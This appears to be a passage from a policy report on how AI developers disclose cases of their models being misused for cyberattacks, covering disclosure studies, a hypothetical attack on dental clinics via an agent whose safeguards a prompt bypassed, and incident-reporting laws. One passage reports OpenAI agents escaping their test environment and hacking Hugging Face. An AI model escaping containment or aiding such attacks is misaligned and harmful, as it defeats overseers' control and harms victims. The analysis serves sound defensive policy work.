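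Better defences lower the break-even point. If publication cut the success rate to 5% instead of 8%, it would help whenever more than 20 of the 100 already knew. If defenders could do nothing with the information, publication could only add breaches. A flaw with an easy patch is closer to the first case, and a misuse technique with no single fix is closer to the second.

The example assumes that newcomers are as good as the attackers who already knew the technique. They are probably worse, or more of them would have found it themselves. If newcomers succeeded half as often, publication in the bottom row would lead to 17 breaches instead of 26, which is still more than the 10 without publication. The example also assumes that defenders improve immediately. If newcomers start at once but the defences take a few months to improve, breaches in the top row would run at a rate of 85 at first, then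 fall to 68.

In practice, nobody knows the real numbers in the first column. The number must by now be close to 100 for the general idea of using an agent to break into networks, but it could be 1 for a particular prompt that one attacker spent weeks developing.

### What happened after publication

Three groups of researchers have counted attacks on software flaws around the time the flaws were published. The earliest study is *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006). The researchers used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no real users, so any attempt to use one is suspicious. They counted attempts to exploit each of 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003.

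The study compared flaws whose publication or patch status changed with flaws whose status stayed the same. Publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per machine per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public removed about 0.48. Publishing the flaw and the patch together added about 0.25, though that increase could easily be due to chance.

Their other calculations don't all support this. In one, patched flaws drew slightly more attacks than public flaws without a patch. When Arora and colleagues allowed for the time since publication and patching, patches again reduced attacks on known flaws, although attacks then rose slowly over time. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, so a few unusual ones could change the result. Honeypots also record attempted attacks rather than damage, and attempts against patched machines usually fail.

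*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study, first published in 2012, that used data from 11 million real computers running Symantec security products. Bilge and Dumitras searched old download records for malicious files that exploited known flaws, to see whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were public, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited that early. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted two and a half years.

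Some attackers already knew about these flaws, but they seem to have been few or careful, because attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. Afterwards, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. This suggests that publishing a flaw can do harm even when some attackers already know about it, because the knowledge can spread from a few state hackers to criminals in general.

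The 100,000-fold increase is the largest, not a typical one. Part of the rise may also come from attackers who already had the flaw and no longer had a reason to save it for special targets. Bilge and Dumitras included only flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, which are probably more attractive to attackers than most. Keeping those flaws secret would have left the original victims exposed for longer.

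The third study comes closest to comparing two disclosure policies. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2013) analysed security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. Some alerts involved flaws that had become public immediately, and others involved flaws that the finder had first reported to the software's maker or security firms. Immediate disclosure made attacks spread sooner and reach slightly more of the clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower.

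In a later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they found no difference in the total. They explain in LSE Business Review that attacks on fully disclosed flaws both started and ended sooner. They infer that full disclosure made defenders act faster, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws.

Even if telling everyone about a flaw doesn't change the total number of attacks, it can hurt companies that patch slowly by making the attacks come sooner. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on a flaw, spread evenly over ten months if the finder tells the maker first and over five months if the finder tells everyone. A company that takes three months to install the patch faces 30 attempts in the first case and 60 in the second. A company that patches in a week faces very few either way.

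Ransbotham and Mitra don't think their results show that limited disclosure is better. They also compared two ways of publishing flaws, rather than comparing publication with silence, and every flaw in their data eventually became known. For misuse reports, the closest equivalent is whether to tell trusted partners a few weeks early. Their results suggest that telling everyone at once would make copying start sooner. The total amount of copying might not stay the same, though, because attackers seem to have stopped when defences caught up, and they may keep using a misuse technique that has no fix.

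### Announcement, patch and exploit code

News of a flaw, its patch and working exploit code often come out within days of each other, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Bilge and Dumitras measured the overall rise in attacks after disclosure and can't say which of the three caused it.

Arora and colleagues found that when a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days when the patch came out at the same time. They think attackers learn from the patch, which is plausible because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what changed. A patch can therefore speed up attacks on people who haven't installed it while protecting those who have. However, the two groups of flaws may also have differed in other ways.

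Attackers can sometimes use a patch to find related flaws that it doesn't fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and Chinese state hackers began exploiting a similar, unpatched flaw in the same program days later. According to the paper, AI is likely to make such flaws easier to find.

There is less evidence on exploit code. Arora and colleagues tested whether flaws drew more attacks when exploit code or an explanation of how to exploit them was public, and found no significant effect. But only 44 of the flaws they studied were attacked, so they could have missed a large effect.

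Researchers can also separate the three by giving an AI model different amounts of information and seeing what it produces. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for 100 known flaws in web software. They tested whether two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, could write a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it.

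| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public description only | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and full code of the changed files | 21% | 34% |

The patch added 5 percentage points for one model and 12 for the other, which fits the idea that attackers learn from patches. With further help from the researchers, the models reached 68% and 72%. All the flaws dated from 2017 to 2024, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Newer models would probably do much better from a description alone.

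In a misuse report, news of the misuse corresponds to the announcement of a flaw, and prompts or attack software correspond to exploit code. The nearest thing to a patch is usually an account ban or a new safeguard. Unlike a patch, a ban gives other attackers almost no technical information. But it stops only one group, whereas a patch can protect everyone who installs it.

### Has AI shortened the time to attack?

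If AI can turn a patch into an attack within hours, defenders have far less time after publication, and the older studies may no longer be a good guide. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for web browsers within hours, starting from public patches. They also report that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only information that was public when each release came out.

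Figures from real attacks are less clear.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Median time from a flaw's public record to its listing as exploited | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck, a security company | Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of disclosure | Flat |
| Mandiant, a security company | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 days in 2023, an estimated −7 days in 2025 |
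| Zero Day Clock, a public dataset | Median time from disclosure to first exploitation | 0 days in 2025 |

Lbath and colleagues calculated the CISA figures and collected those from VulnCheck and Mandiant. They conclude that the time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably shortened. Public exploit code didn't appear earlier either. In 2026, it appeared a median of 5 days after a flaw was recorded, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

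*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses Zero Day Clock data to describe a collapse in the time to exploitation. Among exploited flaws, the share that attackers used at or before disclosure has roughly tripled since 2018. But the paper notes that the data don't prove AI was the cause. The dataset also covers only exploited flaws, which have fallen from about 1.5% of all flaws to under 1%.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. Mandiant's figure had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before AI was finding flaws in real software. A series that starts in 2022 misses most of that drop.

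The mean can also be negative when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The mean time from patch to first attack is −7 days, but the median is 5. A negative average doesn't show that attackers have become quicker at copying published information, because attacks that come before a patch can't have been learned from it. If anything, it suggests that more attackers find flaws for themselves, which in the invented example above would strengthen the case for publication.

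The CISA figures have weaknesses too. The agency lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be days after the attack. The 2026 figure covers only flaws recorded up to mid-July, before that autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. Lbath and colleagues say the records can't yet show whether defenders have kept up or attackers haven't started using AI at scale.

Public records of new flaws, by contrast, more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Few of the records name the tool that found the flaw, so the share found with AI is unknown. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws.

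Defenders were already slow to fix flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite research that found a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. They also cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. Ransbotham and Mitra found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when there were many new flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security teams. If that still holds, publication is riskier in 2026 than it was in years with fewer new flaws.

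AI affects the calculation in the invented example in two opposite ways. It helps more attackers find a technique without reading about it, which makes publication less harmful. There is some sign of this among people who report flaws. Public records credited 2.6 times as many of them in 2026 as in the same months of 2025, and first-time finders received 70% of the credits. But AI also helps more readers use what is published. If half of the uninformed attackers joined instead of a quarter, the break-even point would rise from 50 to about 67. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

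### The case for still publishing demonstration code

Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that researchers should keep publishing proofs of concept. His first example seems to count against him. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for a serious flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours.

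His main argument is that skilled attackers write their own exploits. If researchers withhold their code, those attackers still have exploits, but defenders can't test whether their protections work. He adds that defenders can use AI to turn published code into detection rules within seconds. He accepts that unskilled attackers will run public code they don't understand, but considers this less dangerous than leaving defenders unable to detect skilled ones.

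McKee is probably right about state hackers, but his argument is weaker for the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who can use an exploit but not write one. He doesn't estimate how many attacks published code prevents, so his conclusion that the benefits largely outweigh the risks is a judgement. His employer also sells security products. He does say that reckless disclosure causes real harm and that the industry needs a middle ground.

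AI makes withholding exploit code less useful. If an attacker's model can already write working exploits for 34% of flaws from public information, published code can add at most 66 percentage points, and if the model can do so for 72%, published code can add at most 28. Defenders also gain less from publication as models improve, because they can increasingly write their own test code. Published code still saves both sides time, which may be important in the first few hours.

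The argument is harder to apply to the prompts in a misuse report. A hospital can use a proof of concept to check whether its own server has the flaw, but it can't do much with a prompt that bypassed the safeguards on someone else's AI model. The model's developers need that prompt most, because they can block it. Attack software from a misuse case is more like a proof of concept, since a hospital's security team could run it against a copy of their network to test whether their monitoring detects it.

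## What to publish, share privately or withhold

A developer that catches someone using its model for an attack can share different parts of what it knows with different people at different times, rather than publishing everything or saying nothing.

### One case, five choices

Suppose a developer notices a customer using its agent to attack dental clinics. The agent has tried to break into 60 clinics and succeeded at 12 by exploiting a flaw in an appointment program that 1,000 clinics use. The program's maker doesn't know about the flaw and will need four weeks to write a patch. The developer closes the account the same day. Its logs contain the names of the clinics, details of the flaw, the addresses of the attacker's servers, the prompt that got past the model's safeguards, and the pattern of activity that triggered detection.

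| Choice | What clinics learn | What the program's maker and security firms learn | What other criminals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything, within days | Everything, within days | Everything, while the flaw has no patch |
| Public summary, with details for trusted defenders | Within days, that someone is attacking clinics | The flaw, the server addresses and the prompt, within days | That the attack is possible |
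| Delayed publication | Everything, after four weeks | The maker learns of the flaw at once, and everyone else learns the rest after four weeks | Everything, once there is a patch |
| Pooled statistics | Months later, that health care was among the targets | The same | Almost nothing |
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing from the developer |

Full publication is hard to defend here because anyone could use the flaw for four weeks. The case for it would be stronger if the attacker had used only stolen passwords, since clinics could then have protected themselves at once by requiring a second login step.

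A public summary lets security firms block the attacker's servers and other AI developers check whether the prompt works on their models. But the clinics don't know which program has the flaw. The developer could name the program, without describing the flaw, and advise clinics to disconnect it until the patch arrives. Criminals would then also know where to look, and an AI agent might find the flaw quickly.

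Delay can also do harm, because the gang can carry on with another model. If it breaks into five clinics a week, it will break into 20 more in the four weeks before the patch is ready. Waiting is worthwhile only if publishing immediately would lead copycats to break into more clinics than the warning would save.

Pooled statistics may help a health ministry plan its budget, but they come too late to help these clinics. Withholding everything is worse, because the 12 victims may never find out that someone has their patients' records, and the gang still knows about the flaw.

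A developer can also combine these choices. In this case, the developer could tell the maker and the 12 victims on the first day, and publish a general warning and the server addresses in the first week. Once the patch was out, the developer could publish a fuller account that left out the prompt and the exact pattern that triggered detection.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do

Anthropic has used several of these options. For GTG-1002, it published a summary and shared indicators only with partners, while its study of 832 banned accounts gave mostly pooled statistics. It also published some of the study's results in Verizon's annual data breach report, and says it is discussing with MITRE how the ATT&CK catalogue could cover AI-directed attacks. Its September 2026 report came closer to full publication.

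Pooled statistics are hard to interpret without a total, and Anthropic's summary doesn't give the total number of accounts the company banned. The study would cover most of them if the total were 1,000, but fewer than 2% if it were 50,000.

Google has an unusual advantage because it both runs a major model and investigates break-ins. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, Google's threat analysts compare Gemini logs with evidence from real incidents, such as malware left on a victim's machines. This lets them see what an attacker asked for and what happened afterwards, while most developers see only the requests.

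OpenAI's report of October 2025 mapped attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK, which lets security teams compare it with what their own defences cover.

All three companies have a lot of freedom over what they reveal and when. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* says developers share findings only when it suits them. Anthropic did publicise spies using its own product, but publicity about a stopped attack can also be good for business, so the example doesn't show what a company would do with a case that only embarrassed it.

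### A coordinator, a database and an exchange

The most detailed proposal for sharing came before the recorded agent attacks. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted the way security researchers report software flaws to "dual-use" AI capabilities, meaning those that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts while designing the proposal.

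In their system, a finder is anyone who discovers such an ability, for example a developer, an outside tester or a government evaluator. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally a US government office, which decides how serious the report is and passes it to defenders such as government agencies, AI companies and security teams. The public learns later, to give defenders as much time as possible.

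O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which a developer discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result, and the developer tightens its security. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

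That year may be optimistic, given how closely open-weight models now follow the best closed ones. Many organisations are also slow to install patches, so even a timely warning might not be enough.

O'Brien and colleagues say their plan works only if attackers don't yet know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. In a misuse case, at least one attacker already knows about the ability and has had access to such a model. Early private sharing can still keep the method from other attackers, but it can't give defenders a head start on the person who was caught.

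The plan covers model capabilities, so it would need some changes to handle reports of crimes. The coordinator may be the most useful part to keep, because a developer with evidence about dental clinics is unlikely to know whom to call, and an office that does know could save several days. O'Brien and colleagues intend it as a minimum, so companies could still warn each other directly.

The database that Aguirre and colleagues recommend would record links between AI misuse and malicious activity, for example that accounts making certain kinds of request often turn up later in ransomware cases. Researchers could use it to estimate how often misuse leads to a real break-in, which they can rarely determine from developers' logs alone. If it included similar attacks carried out without AI, it might also provide a baseline for comparison.

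The phrase "widely accessible" does not make clear whether a small clinic, a journalist or anyone with an email address could search the database. Aguirre and colleagues also recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. Developers would then have to disclose risk before an attack, whereas misuse reports come after one.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments found an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to collect signals from AI developers, cloud companies and others whose systems host AI agents. The proposal is modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, a clearing house for signs of online fraud.

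An exchange could catch attacks that no single company would recognise. Suppose someone uses one company's model to study a hospital's suppliers, another company's model to write a program, and a third company's servers to run it. Each step might look like ordinary work. If all three companies report the same payment details to the exchange, it can link the steps. But the companies would be sharing information about customers who may have done nothing wrong, so an exchange would need rules on privacy and correcting mistakes. It would also miss any step that used a privately run open-weight model.

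### What developers must tell a government

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines such incidents narrowly (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

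For most cyberattacks, the relevant part of the definition is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The invented attack on 12 dental clinics falls far below that level of harm. Even a misuse case that caused billions of dollars of damage might not count, because a criminal who picks the targets and approves the main steps, as GTG-1002's operators did, is arguably supervising the model. SB 53 therefore requires very little reporting of the kind of misuse that developers have mostly reported so far.

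In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and, without a human attacker, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

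A bill introduced in December 2026 would lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of the bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, considers it unclear whether any incident in the past year was reportable. An attack that cost clinics money but hurt nobody might still fall outside the law. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

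The EU's duty is broader but vaguer. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises as a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the first report is due within two days if the model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

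The Code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act doesn't make it entirely clear how serious an incident has to be before developers must report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

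So the dental case might be reportable in the EU, if the AI Office considers 12 break-ins a serious breach. The Office can also question developers without waiting for a report. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent them its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

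### What they must tell the public

These incident reports go to officials, and California exempts them from its public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), the state may remove what companies call trade secrets even from the copies it sends to legislators and the governor. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. The AI Act requires companies to report incidents to the AI Office, but not to the public.

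SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. Readers can learn from these documents what a company thinks its model could do, but not how criminals have recently used it.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a voluntary declaration signed by nine governments and nine companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies, but not Google. The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This could make uplift tests easier to compare.

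The Call's promises on incidents are weaker. Signatories say they are committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, and they recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents. But they set no deadline and only agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Call too weak. That seems fair for misuse reporting, since a signatory could withhold the dental case without clearly breaking a promise.

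| | Duty to tell a government | Duty to tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Yes, within 15 days or 24 hours, but only for very severe incidents | Risk frameworks and assessment summaries, not incident reports |
| EU (AI Act) | Yes, without undue delay, for "serious incidents" | None for incident reports |
| Paris Call | Voluntary, with no deadline | Voluntary, for non-sensitive evaluation findings |

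Reporting an incident to a government doesn't guarantee that anyone warns the potential victims. California's SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't require them to alert a clinic that may be attacked next. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It describes how to sort those reports as one of the state's early design choices, and whether a warning goes out in time may depend on that sorting.

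### What private sharing costs

Private warnings reach only members of the group that shares them. If 150 of the 1,000 clinics belong to such a group, the other 850 get no warning, and those clinics probably have the weakest defences. California offers its public bodies free membership of a national information-sharing centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That could help a county hospital, but the offer doesn't cover a private dentist.

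Defenders of private sharing can reply that small clinics don't read technical reports but rely on security products, so they benefit without doing anything if the makers of those products get the details. Private sharing works well for server addresses and malicious files, which a product can block automatically. It works less well when someone at the clinic has to disconnect a program or change a password, so that advice should be public.

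A larger group makes leaks more likely. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 members and over 99% with 500. Attackers may also join, since some have already registered on a security research platform to read what it held about them. The operators of a "widely accessible" database should therefore assume that attackers will read it, and share detection rules and working prompts only with a smaller group.

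Outsiders also can't check evidence that is withheld, which was one of the complaints about the GTG-1002 report. A government agency that received the evidence could publicly confirm that the attack happened without releasing the evidence itself. Developers could also publish indicators after a few months, and outsiders could still compare them with old records. This would probably do little harm, provided that investigators no longer needed the indicators.

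Companies can still mislead readers by choosing which cases to reveal, even if every report they publish is accurate. Suppose a developer caught seven attackers after one week each and three others after 20 weeks each. If it publishes only the first seven cases, readers will think it takes a week to catch an attacker, when the average is 6.7 weeks.

Developers could reduce this problem by stating how many cases they left out and why. SB 53 already has a similar rule for the risk documents it makes companies publish. Companies may remove sensitive parts, but must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. Employees are another check, and the governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. California also accepts incident reports from members of the public.

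Victims' reports are unlikely to fill the gaps. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

A law could instead require developers to report every misuse case confidentially. O'Brien and colleagues warn that unclear rules can lead companies to report too much, for fear of liability, and overwhelm the people who read the reports. Anthropic's 832 accounts alone would have meant about 16 reports a week. A narrower duty to report only cases with evidence of a successful break-in would probably produce far fewer reports and would include the dental clinics. But it would also give companies a reason not to search thoroughly for that evidence, unless someone outside could check their logs.
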